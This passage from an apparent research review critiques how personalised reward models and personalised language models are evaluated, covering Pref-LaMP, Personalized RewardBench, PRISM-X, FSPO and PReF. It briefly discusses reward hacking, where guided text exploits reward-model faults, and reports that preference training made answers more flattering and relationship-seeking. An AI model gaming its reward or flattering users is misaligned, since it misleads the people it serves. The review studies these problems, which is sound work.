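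The main measure is ROUGE-1, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts the single words that two texts share. The table shows results for titles written by a 7B Qwen model. "Own win rate" is how often the reward model that guided a title scored it above the unguided title.

| Method | Pairwise accuracy | Policy accuracy | Own win rate | ROUGE-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | – | – | – | 45.5 |
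| Pooled model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 99.9% | 46.0 |
| Pooled model, score averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 84.4% | 38.9 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0% | 66.5% | 96.3% | 41.1 |
| Small network for each user, averaged version | 67.3% | 64.0% | 69.9% | 45.9 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 48.4% | 37.6 |
| Random past examples in the prompt | – | 74.7% | – | 47.4 |
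| Similar past examples in the prompt | – | – | – | 48.9 |

The pooled model and LoRe differ by 19 points in pairwise accuracy, but their titles match the researchers' equally well. In-context learning with eight similar past examples beat the best guided method by 2.9 points. This advantage depends on the size of the language model. The best guided methods led by about 1.5 points at 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, while in-context learning led by 1.7 points at 3B. Current chatbots are far larger than 7B, so the trend favours putting examples in the prompt.

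Some of that gain may not come from personal style. Any set of examples shows the model what an academic title looks like, and examples with similar abstracts also supply likely words for the new title. A fair control would prompt the model with another researcher's titles on the same subject.

Titles guided by the pooled model, LoRe and the averaged small networks scored within 0.05 points of each other at all four sizes of language model. Three such different reward models would be unlikely to produce such similar scores at every size unless the guidance had very little effect on the text.

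### Does Pref-LaMP measure preference?

The pooled model reached 85% on the Pref-LaMP pairs without any information about the researcher, probably because the rejected title belongs to a different abstract. A model can often tell which title fits the abstract even when the two papers are on similar subjects. No personalised method beat the pooled model, so there is no evidence from these pairs that any of them learned a researcher's style.

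This also weakens the conclusion that ranking and generation are unrelated. The language model is given the abstract, so it will normally write a title on the right subject, and a reward model that is good at matching titles to abstracts has little to add. A better test would pair the researcher's title with one that someone else wrote for the same abstract. Rezk and colleagues tried using a language model to write the rejected titles, but a simple classifier could tell them apart from human ones.

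Similarity to the user's title is also an imperfect measure. Suppose a researcher called a paper "Sparse Attention for Long Documents". The title "Efficient Transformers for Lengthy Texts" shares only one word in five with it, but the researcher might like it just as well. "Sparse Attention for Short Documents" shares four words in five but misdescribes the paper. People may also prefer a title they would never have thought of, and the title of a paper with several authors may not reflect anyone's personal style. One clear strength of the measure is that its results don't depend on a reward model or language model.

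### Circular win rates

The pooled model scored its own guided titles above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, while ROUGE-1 rose by only half a point. Rezk and colleagues call this circular evaluation, because the same reward model both guides the text and scores it. They note that earlier work on guided decoding used such win rates.

If the same reward model picks the best of N answers and then decides whether that answer wins, the win rate can be high even when the answers are no better. Suppose the reward model scores every answer at random. The system generates 16 answers, keeps the one with the highest score, and compares it with one new answer. The kept answer loses only if the new answer has the highest score of all 17, so its win rate is 16/17, or 94%. In general, the win rate is N/(N + 1), which reaches 98% with 64 answers.

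Rezk and colleagues interpret the 99.9% as severe reward hacking, meaning that the guided text exploits faults in the reward model. That may be right, but it fits poorly with their finding that the pooled model's outputs were identical to those of much less accurate methods. If guidance barely changed the titles, the pooled model may have been reacting to a consistent formatting difference between guided and unguided text. In either case, titles of equal measured quality had win rates of 99.9%, 73.7% and 69.9% under three reward models, so the win rate reflects the choice of reward model more than the quality of the titles.

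PReF's result on relabelled PRISM data may be circular in a weaker sense, because language models both supplied the preferences and judged the answers.

### A benchmark built from rubrics

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that accuracy on the right benchmark predicts the quality of generated answers. Its 2,830 questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset of real people's questions. Each question has a rubric listing about five things the asker wanted the answer to cover, drawn from the asker's own longer description of what they needed.

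For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers of up to 100 words. Both prompts contained the user's past questions. One also listed the rubric's points as things to cover, and the other listed them as things to avoid. The benchmark treats the answer written to cover the points as preferred.

The highest accuracy was 75.94%, from Gemini 3 Flash on lifestyle questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 67% and 74% across the three subject areas, and GPT-5.1 between 65% and 71%. Ma, Gao and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle with personalisation, but the models didn't have the user's profile in these tests. With the profile and the rubric, Gemini scored 98% to 99%. The 76% therefore measures how often a generally sensible choice matches the rubric, and a stronger model might not do much better without information about the user.

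Adding the raw profile made general reward models less accurate. Using a separate model to first turn the profile into a predicted rubric restored their accuracy and often raised it above the original level.

The paired answers also differ in general quality, although the paper describes them as equivalent. Human annotators rated the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones between 4.3 and 4.6. In the paper's example, a doctoral student asks whether to tell a supervisor about being bored. The preferred answer recommends an open conversation. Almost anyone would choose it over the rejected answer, which suggests changing the research and never addresses whether to tell the supervisor.

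### Six reward models

To test whether reward models with higher benchmark accuracy lead to better answers, Ma, Gao and colleagues used six reward models to improve a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with best-of-16 sampling and with PPO. Another language model scored the new answers against the rubrics. The untrained model's average score was 0.136.

| Reward model | Mean benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
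| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The paper calls the correlation strong, but the table doesn't support this. The least accurate reward model, which was close to guessing on the benchmark, produced the second-best answers with both methods. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six models, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Without InternLM2 7B, which came first on everything, the correlations fall to −0.3 and −0.1.

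The paper's most impressive figures, 0.92 and 0.93, come from normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that gives most of its weight to the top of the ranking. With six models and the paper's formula, any ranking that puts the right model first scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order.

The paper also reports narrow margins of error for each reward model's accuracy, because it has about a thousand pairs per subject area. These margins don't account for the small number of reward models.

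Converting the two rankings to Kendall's tau gives 0.20 for best-of-16 and 0.33 for PPO. Rezk and colleagues reported 0.08 to 0.31 on the Reddit summaries and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. They compared accuracy with policy accuracy rather than with generated text, but the papers' correlations are about equally weak. The papers seem to conflict mostly because they describe these correlations differently. Seo and Lee (2026) report in *P-Check* that their personalised reward model improved both accuracy and generation, which can happen for one model even if the correlation across models is weak.

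Another reason the PPO scores are hard to interpret is that Ma, Gao and colleagues set the penalty for moving away from the starting model to zero. This penalty normally protects against exploiting the reward model. Two of the six trained models were worse than the untrained one. The scores may partly reflect how hard each reward model is to exploit, which accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't measure.

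### Is the decoding method to blame?

A later paper by three of the same researchers, *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), makes it possible to separate the decoding method from the reward model. They had a 7B Qwen model write 64 candidates for each prompt, which included the user's profile. They then used ROUGE-L to measure how much a selector could gain by picking the candidate most similar to a reference text. ROUGE-L scores the overlap of words that appear in the same order in both texts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

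An oracle with access to the reference sets the upper limit by picking the closest candidate. The headroom is the difference in score between the oracle's choice and a single random candidate. If a random candidate scores 0.20, the oracle's choice 0.30 and a reward model's choice 0.22, the reward model has captured 20% of the headroom.

They also trained a factorised ranking model, which leaves the understanding of language to the generator and learns only the scoring. Its score is

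r = f(h_x, h_u, h_y)

The function f is a small network with 2.8 million parameters, which the researchers trained to predict each candidate's ROUGE-L score. Its three inputs are the generator's internal summaries of the question x, the user's profile u and the candidate y. If the system saves these summaries during generation, f can score 64 candidates in a tenth of a millisecond, while an 8B reward model takes over two seconds.

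The same ranking model can also steer decoding. When the generator is uncertain about the next token, the system shifts the generator's choice to raise the predicted score. The last column of the table shows results for steering only when uncertainty is very high, which is rare.

| Task | Headroom captured by the best general reward model | Ranking model, best of 64 | Ranking model, steering | Almost no steering |
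| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News headlines | 4% | 0.159 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Paper titles | 2% | 0.396 | 0.382 | 0.382 |
| Tweets | 8% | 0.412 | 0.426 | 0.423 |
| Arts questions | −5% | 0.155 | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| Lifestyle questions | −5% | 0.149 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Society questions | 0% | 0.150 | 0.140 | 0.139 |
| Amazon recommendations | 23% | 0.265 | 0.200 | 0.204 |
| Yelp recommendations | 6% | 0.192 | 0.170 | 0.171 |
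| Google recommendations | 11% | 0.169 | 0.136 | 0.135 |

With the same ranking model, best-of-64 beat steering on eight of the nine tasks. Steered answers stopped after 48 tokens, which may have lowered their scores on the longer tasks. Steering made no difference on average, with a mean score of 0.207 with steering and 0.208 with almost none. Ma, Zhang and Zhao report that steering is usually about as good as picking the best of one to four candidates. But they drew the candidates at random and had the steered model take the top-scoring token at every step, which probably explains most of the gain they attribute to steering.

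So a scorer that chooses well between finished answers can still be useless for guiding a model token by token. Some of the poor results that Rezk and colleagues found may therefore come from guided decoding rather than the personalised reward models. The paper titles come from the same kind of data as Pref-LaMP, and there too the steered score stayed at 0.382 when the researchers changed the steering strength tenfold.

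With best-of-N, however, even the best of the four general reward models captured less than 12% of the headroom on eight tasks. An 8B reward model fine-tuned for each task captured only 22% to 70%. Part of the headroom is unattainable, because one of the 64 candidates will share more words with the reference by luck, and no selector could identify it without seeing the reference.

The ranking model also doesn't need the right user's information to select well. When Ma, Zhang and Zhao gave it and several personalised reward models, including LoRe, VPL and PAL, another user's information on the recommendation tasks, ROUGE-L changed by at most 0.0008. They explain that the profile had already influenced every candidate through the prompt, so the selector only needed a good general model of what the reference texts look like. As in the in-context results on Pref-LaMP, any personalisation came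 from the prompt.

### Is it the judge?

The two papers on LaMP-QA questions show how much the results depend on the scoring method. Both used best-of-N with InternLM2 7B and Skywork 8B. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the average rubric score from 0.136 to 0.226 with InternLM2 and to 0.187 with Skywork. But when answers were scored by word overlap with a reference answer, choosing the best of 64 with either model gave no improvement over a single candidate.

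The two papers differ in their generators as well as their judges. The first used a 0.5B model, whose weak answers leave plenty of room for improvement in general quality, and the second used a 7B model. But a reward model could easily help an answer cover more of what the asker wanted without bringing its wording closer to one particular text.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao write that the target user wrote the reference answers in all nine datasets, but according to their appendix, the references for the three LaMP-QA tasks are the ones released with Personalized RewardBench, and Gemini generated those. On these tasks, ROUGE-L therefore measures similarity to an answer Gemini generated for the user.

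Ma, Gao and colleagues used the same rubrics to build the benchmark pairs and to judge the new answers, which gives their benchmark an advantage over PRISM as a predictor of the rubric scores. They report that the judge agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but those pairs are much easier to judge than two mediocre answers from a small model, because one answer was written to cover the rubric and the other to avoid it.

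Giving the judge the user's profile can also change the result. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, a judge without the profile preferred the unpersonalised answer in 62.5% of comparisons. With the true profile, this fell to 54.8%. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of the drop, so that share came from the match between answer and user, and the rest came from giving the judge any profile.

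Even the informed judge preferred the unpersonalised answer slightly more often. Length may be one reason, because every assistant except GPT-5.5 tended to write shorter answers when it had a profile, and those that shortened their answers most did worst. A comparison that held length constant would show whether the judge disliked the personalisation or just the shorter answers.

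## Which models do real people prefer when they try them?

In the human half of PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues asked users which answers they preferred, instead of relying on substitutes such as rubrics, reference texts and model judges. In September 2025, 530 people from the original PRISM study returned to talk to four language models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from each participant's own ratings from 2023, and another from everyone's pooled ratings. Participants liked both better than an unmodified model but barely distinguished between the two.

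### Four models side by side

The generic model was an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The pooled and personalised models both started from it. The pooled model had ordinary DPO training, and the personalised model also learned user embeddings.

The fourth model was an unmodified Llama with a description of the participant in its prompt. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of four versions. The model had 8 or 70 billion parameters, and the prompt contained either demographic facts alone or those facts plus a short profile. GPT-4o had written the profile from the participant's stated wishes, conversations and ratings in PRISM.

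The participants were born in 52 countries and lived in 32. Each took part in four rounds, three of which used PRISM's instructions on what to talk about. The fourth was about emotional wellbeing, a new topic on which the trained models had no PRISM data.

In each round, participants wrote an opening message, saw one answer from each model in random order, and picked their favourite. They then continued all four conversations for at least two minutes, usually sending about three messages to each model. Finally, they ranked the models, rated each from 0 to 100, and bid for a weekly subscription to each.

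### The P-DPO objective

Kirk and colleagues trained the personalised model with P-DPO, the version of DPO in Li and colleagues' P-RLHF framework. It makes DPO's implicit reward depend on the user u:

r(x, y, u) = β log(π(y|x, u) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π_ref is the unmodified Llama, which has no information about the user. If user u preferred answer A to answer B, the loss for that pair is

−α log sigmoid(r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u)) − (1 − α) log sigmoid(r(x, A, u₀) − r(x, B, u₀))

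The first term uses the embedding of the person who made the choice, and the second uses the embedding of a generic user, u₀. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

Both terms push the model towards the answer that this user chose, but a user's own embedding appears only in the loss for that user's pairs, while the generic embedding appears in the loss for everyone's. Suppose again that 70% of users prefer A and 30% prefer B. With the generic embedding, their choices partly cancel and leave a gap of about 0.85 in A's favour, as in a pooled model. For a user in the minority, the user-specific term pushes only towards B.

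If training has produced a gap of 2 in B's favour for that minority user, the user-specific term is only 0.13 before weighting by α, but the generic term is 1.21. Training can't remove the generic loss without increasing the loss on the majority's pairs, so the generic embedding still represents the average user.

At α = 0, the user embeddings get no training and the method reduces to ordinary DPO with a fixed prefix. At α = 1, the generic embedding gets no training, which would leave the model with nothing useful for a new user.

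Each embedding takes up the space of ten tokens and is a weighted mixture of components that all users share, so the model has to learn only a set of weights for each person. Everyone in PRISM-X already had an embedding from the 2023 data, so the experiment tests personalisation only for users the model had already seen.

The pooled and personalised models had the same starting point and the same preference data, which is true of few comparisons on PRISM. They still differed in their loss function and number of parameters. A cleaner test would also have included the personalised model with the generic embedding or another participant's embedding, so that only the personal information changed.

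### What people chose

The models rank in the same order on all the main measures. The last four rows of the table compare each model with the generic one.

| | Personalised | Pooled | Generic | Prompted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourite first answer | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of being the favourite first answer | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversations | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
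| Rating out of 100 | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Weekly subscription bid | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | $0 | −$0.22 |

After an adjustment for technical failures, participants picked the personalised model about 1.46 times as often as the generic one (odds of 1.46). The advantage of the two trained models was no smaller on emotional wellbeing than on the topics from PRISM.

Participants bid for each model using a standard method from economics, naming the most they would pay, up to $10 a week. They were told that the system would pick one model at random and sell a subscription at cost to anyone who had bid at least that much. Because a bid decided whether someone bought but not the price, participants had no reason to misstate their limit. The average bid was $2.96. No subscriptions were actually available, as the researchers explained afterwards, so the bids are better evidence of the models' relative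 appeal than of what people would pay.

Participants also said which model seemed most personalised to them. Their answers ranked the models in the same order as their preferences, and in 79% of opening choices they named the same model for both. They judged both the pooled model, which had no information about them, and the generic model to be more personalised than the prompted model, which had their details. People seem to call an answer personal when they like it, so their judgements are a poor test of whether a model is personalised.

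Participants' behaviour matched their stated preferences less well. The model they wrote to first, or most often, was the one they preferred by other measures in only about 30% to 39% of cases. Participants gave slightly more attention to the personalised model than to the generic one, but its lead over the pooled model on these measures was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Personalised against pooled

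People rated the personalised model 1.46 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 2.8. The difference was statistically significant but very small, since ratings varied with a standard deviation of about 22 points even after accounting for the person, the model and the topic.

The other measures of preference are less clear. The lead in first-answer choices and the ten-cent lead in bids both fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. In the final rankings, the difference in first places could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.31). Using the full rankings, Kirk and colleagues estimate that the personalised model would beat the pooled one 51% of the time (interval 49% to 53%).

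Even the result for ratings depends on how the researchers handled technical failures. In 6.7% of conversations, a model produced an error message instead of an answer at least once. Participants rated a model about 56 points lower when this happened on the first turn, and the pooled model failed most often. Readers can calculate the gap between the two models from the appendix, which gives results for six ways of handling these failures.

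| Treatment of failures | Personalised model's lead in ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Ignore them | 4.0 points |
| Adjust for any failure | 2.9 points |
| Adjust separately for first-turn and later failures | 1.5 points |
| Drop the failed conversations | 0.9 points |
| Drop every round with a failure | 0.7 points |
| Drop every participant who saw a failure | 0.4 points |

The third row is the paper's main analysis. The last three rows remove the failures instead of adjusting for them, and there the lead is smaller than its likely margin of error of 1.3 to 1.5 points. Dropping participants leaves only 399 people, but the estimates also shrink steadily as the data get cleaner. Some of the 1.46-point lead may therefore still come from the pooled model's extra failures.

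PRISM-X can't show that the two models are equally good. Reliably distinguishing a true win rate of 51% from 50% would take nearly 20,000 independent comparisons, and the experiment had about 2,100 rounds. PRISM-X can rule out a large average benefit for these participants, because the top of the interval for the win rate is only 53%. A few people might still have gained a lot, but with four rankings from each person, it would be hard to tell who they were.

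The gap may be small because people mostly like the same things, or because PRISM contains too few choices per person for a model to learn what is distinctive about each. The pooled model may also have adapted to users indirectly, through their messages, in which case some of its advantage over the generic model came from personalisation.

### Longer answers

Training also made the answers longer. First answers averaged 355 characters for the two trained models, 306 for the generic one and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that participants would pick an answer by 1.57. Kirk and colleagues rely on first answers here because later in a conversation preference could affect length, with people writing more to models they already like.

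As a rough estimate from these figures, the trained models' extra 49 characters would multiply their odds by 1.57 to the power 0.49, or about 1.25. The observed odds were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the personalised one, so length could account for most of the pooled model's advantage and a little over half of the personalised model's. The prompted model's shorter answers would reduce its odds to about 0.82, close to the observed 0.80.

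In the paper's own analysis, the personalised model still had a significant advantage over the generic one in first choices, rankings and ratings after controlling for length. The pooled model's advantage shrank more than the personalised model's, and the prompted model's disadvantage was no longer significant in first choices or rankings.

Kirk and colleagues take the personalised model's remaining advantage as a sign that adapting to individuals helps in ways other than making answers longer, but only a comparison with the pooled model can test this. The personalised and pooled models wrote first answers of about the same length, so length probably doesn't explain the gap between them, but that gap was small.

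### Flattery and friendliness

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' answers on four traits, each from 1 to 10. They then estimated how much each trait raised participants' ratings, holding length and the other three traits constant.

| Trait | Change with training | Rating points for each point of the trait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | +4.9 |
| Flattery and easy agreement | +0.50 | +2.3 |
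| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.1 |
| Firm opinions | −0.11 | No clear effect |

Relationship-seeking means acting as a friend rather than a tool, for example by claiming to share the user's experiences. Multiplying the two columns roughly estimates how much each change added. Greater specificity added about 2.2 points, flattery 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7. So the largest part of this gain came from specificity, which users have good reason to want, but nearly half came from flattery and relationship-seeking, which may not be good for them.

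These are correlations, and a conversation that is going well may itself make both sides more agreeable. The trait scores also come from a language model, GPT-5.4. The researchers checked that repeated scoring gave similar results, but this does not show that people would agree with the scores.

The increase in flattery is still a concern, because participants asked for something different when they wrote instructions for an ideal chatbot. Kirk and colleagues sorted these instructions into 20 themes, and about half of them concern accuracy, honesty, sources or impartiality. Yet people rated more flattering answers higher in actual conversations. A model trained on such ratings will tend to become more flattering, whether it is pooled or personalised.

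Short tests can't show whether a model's agreeableness does harm. Kirk and colleagues cite other studies in which flattering chatbots made people behave less considerately, and repeated contact with relationship-seeking chatbots led to emotional attachment. Participants in PRISM-X spent a few minutes with each model, so they couldn't find out whether its agreeableness would become tiresome or lead them to a bad decision.

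### Why did the prompted model lose?

The prompted model's last place is surprising because many commercial assistants also rely on a profile in the prompt. The prompted model used 17 to 58 times as many tokens to describe the user as the personalised model.

The overall loss of 3.6 points is an average across both model sizes, and most of it came from the larger one. Participants with the 70-billion-parameter model rated it about 6 points lower than others rated the 8-billion-parameter one. The type of profile made less than a point of difference. The smaller model's average rating, about 58, was within a point or so of what the generic model would get under the same statistical adjustments, so a profile had little effect on the smaller model's rating.

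It is unclear why the 70B model did so badly. It may have written shorter answers, since length accounts for much of the prompted models' disadvantage overall. Participants never saw it without a profile, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the profile from that of using a different model.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't optimise the prompts and that prompting probably works better with frontier models. Current commercial models are much better at inferring what someone wants from a description. The result is a good reason to be cautious about prompting small open models, but it is weak evidence about the assistants most people use.

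### Do preferences last two years?

The personalised model used ratings from November 2023, about 22 months before the new experiment. In that time, the share of participants using language models every day rose from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19% to 2%.

Their stated preferences changed much less. Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own instructions from 2023, and 92% agreed that these still represented their wishes. Just under half edited the text when given the option, changing 121 characters on average. Of the 20 themes, only personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% of participants to 50%.

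This probably overstates how stable people's preferences are. People easily agree with their own earlier statements, and when they start from an old text, they tend to keep most of it. Having participants write new instructions before seeing their old ones would have been a harder test. Stable instructions also don't imply stable choices, since stated priorities only weakly predicted choices in the original study.

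The participants also rated six ways a model might learn about them on how useful, comfortable and respectful of their autonomy each would be. Written instructions averaged 76 out of 100, ratings of answers 73, full chat history 64, demographics 61, psychological traits 50 and physical reactions recorded by a camera 36. P-DPO learns from ratings of answers, a source of information that most people accept.

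### Limits of the experiment

About a third of the original 1,500 participants returned. They resembled the full sample in age, gender, ethnicity and region, but people who come back for a second study may be more interested in chatbots than those who don't. Like PRISM, the sample is also skewed towards White and educated people.

The experiment may have understated how useful personalisation can be. The user embeddings came from at most a few dozen comparisons per person, between answers from 2023 that PRISM had limited to 50 words. If individual tastes changed more than shared ones after that, the delay would have hurt the personalised model more than the pooled one. A larger and more recent set of choices from each person might produce a wider gap between the two models.

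Other features of the study favoured personalisation. Every participant was a seen user. Participants also judged the models on conversation alone, so their ratings don't measure the losses on safety and reasoning tests that training on preferences can cause.

### FSPO: fifty people and eleven questions

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher win rate with real people, but against baselines that are easier to beat. Like group preference optimisation, few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO) treats each user as a small learning problem. The prompt contains a few of the user's past choices and a new question, and training raises the probability of the answer that the user preferred. Unlike group preference optimisation, FSPO trains the language model that writes the answers, Llama 3.2 3B.

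The training data came from invented users. For the task they later tested on people, Singh and colleagues created 1,500 personas that varied in age, gender and location. A short persona often didn't determine which answer the user would prefer. In those cases, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a detail to the persona that would justify the choice. Before this step, the labels had an entropy of 0.64 nats, close to the 0.69 of a coin toss. Afterwards the entropy was 0.13, so the users' preferences had become highly consistent.

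For the human study, the researchers recruited 50 people, balanced by gender and continent, through Prolific. They first chose between pairs of answers, and FSPO used these choices as its examples. The participants then compared FSPO's answers with a competing model's on questions from a set of 11. The questions resembled requests for recommendations, such as travel tips, and avoided politics and values.

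Participants preferred FSPO to the unmodified Llama 68.2% of the time. They preferred it to a Llama fine-tuned on varied answers from the same dataset, but without the preferences, 72.3% of the time, so the fine-tuned Llama was probably the weaker baseline. The first figure comes from at most 550 comparisons, since there were 50 people and 11 questions. If all 550 were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 points. It is probably larger, because one person's choices aren't independent.

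The human study didn't include a pooled model. The test with simulated users included what appears to be one, trained with the same kind of loss as FSPO but without the user's examples. It beat the unmodified Llama 72.4% of the time, compared with 82.6% for FSPO. If it was a pooled model, learning what the simulated users liked in general would account for about two thirds of FSPO's margin above 50%. If the proportion were the same for real people, a pooled model would have won about 62% of comparisons against the unmodified Llama, and personalisation would have added about six percentage points.

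### PReF: a choice among rewrites

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF against a much stronger opponent, GPT-4o, with 28 volunteers (25 according to an appendix). All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT with a background in science or engineering. For each of 30 questions, they chose between two answers. The researchers used the first 15 choices to set each person's weights on the basic rewards and the last 15 to measure the result. The volunteers didn't know that the task had two parts.

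The researchers couldn't train GPT-4o, so they had it rewrite its default answer many times, using a random pair of traits for each rewrite, such as formal and concise. PReF then chose the rewrite that best matched the volunteer's weights. The selected answers beat the defaults 67% of the time, with a confidence interval from 57% to 77%. That interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent comparisons would give, so the researchers seem to have allowed for differences between people.

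Some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the few traits in their data may not have included anything the second group cared about.

The volunteer study didn't include a pooled model either. The researchers compared PReF with one only on simulated users, where PReF did much better. The volunteers' second drafts may have been better than the first for any reader, or may have had traits that appealed to nearly everyone in a group of such similar people. Having a pooled reward model select from the same rewrites would have shown how much the personal weights added.

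### Comparing the three studies

The percentages for PRISM-X in this table are the estimated head-to-head win rates from participants' full rankings.

| | PRISM-X | FSPO | PReF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 530 returning PRISM participants | 50 people from Prolific | 28 volunteers from two universities |
| Choices used to personalise | Made two years earlier | Made in the same study | 15, made in the same session |
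| Win rate against an unmodified model | 59% (Llama 8B) | 68% (Llama 3B) | 67% (GPT-4o) |
| Win rate against a pooled model with the same data | 51% | Not tested on people | Not tested on people |

FSPO and PReF may well adapt to individuals better than the P-DPO model did, since both used choices their participants had just made and had to answer a narrower range of questions. But their higher win rates don't establish this, because the studies used different opponents, questions and people. In PRISM-X, the pooled model beat the unmodified one 58% of the time, almost as often as the personalised model did. Without a pooled model for comparison, researchers would have credited nearly all of that advantage to personalisation.

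Both smaller studies could have checked for individual fit by sometimes giving participants an answer personalised for someone else. This control needs no extra training and would show whether the volunteers who nearly always preferred PReF's answers liked their own version in particular or would have liked almost any rewrite.
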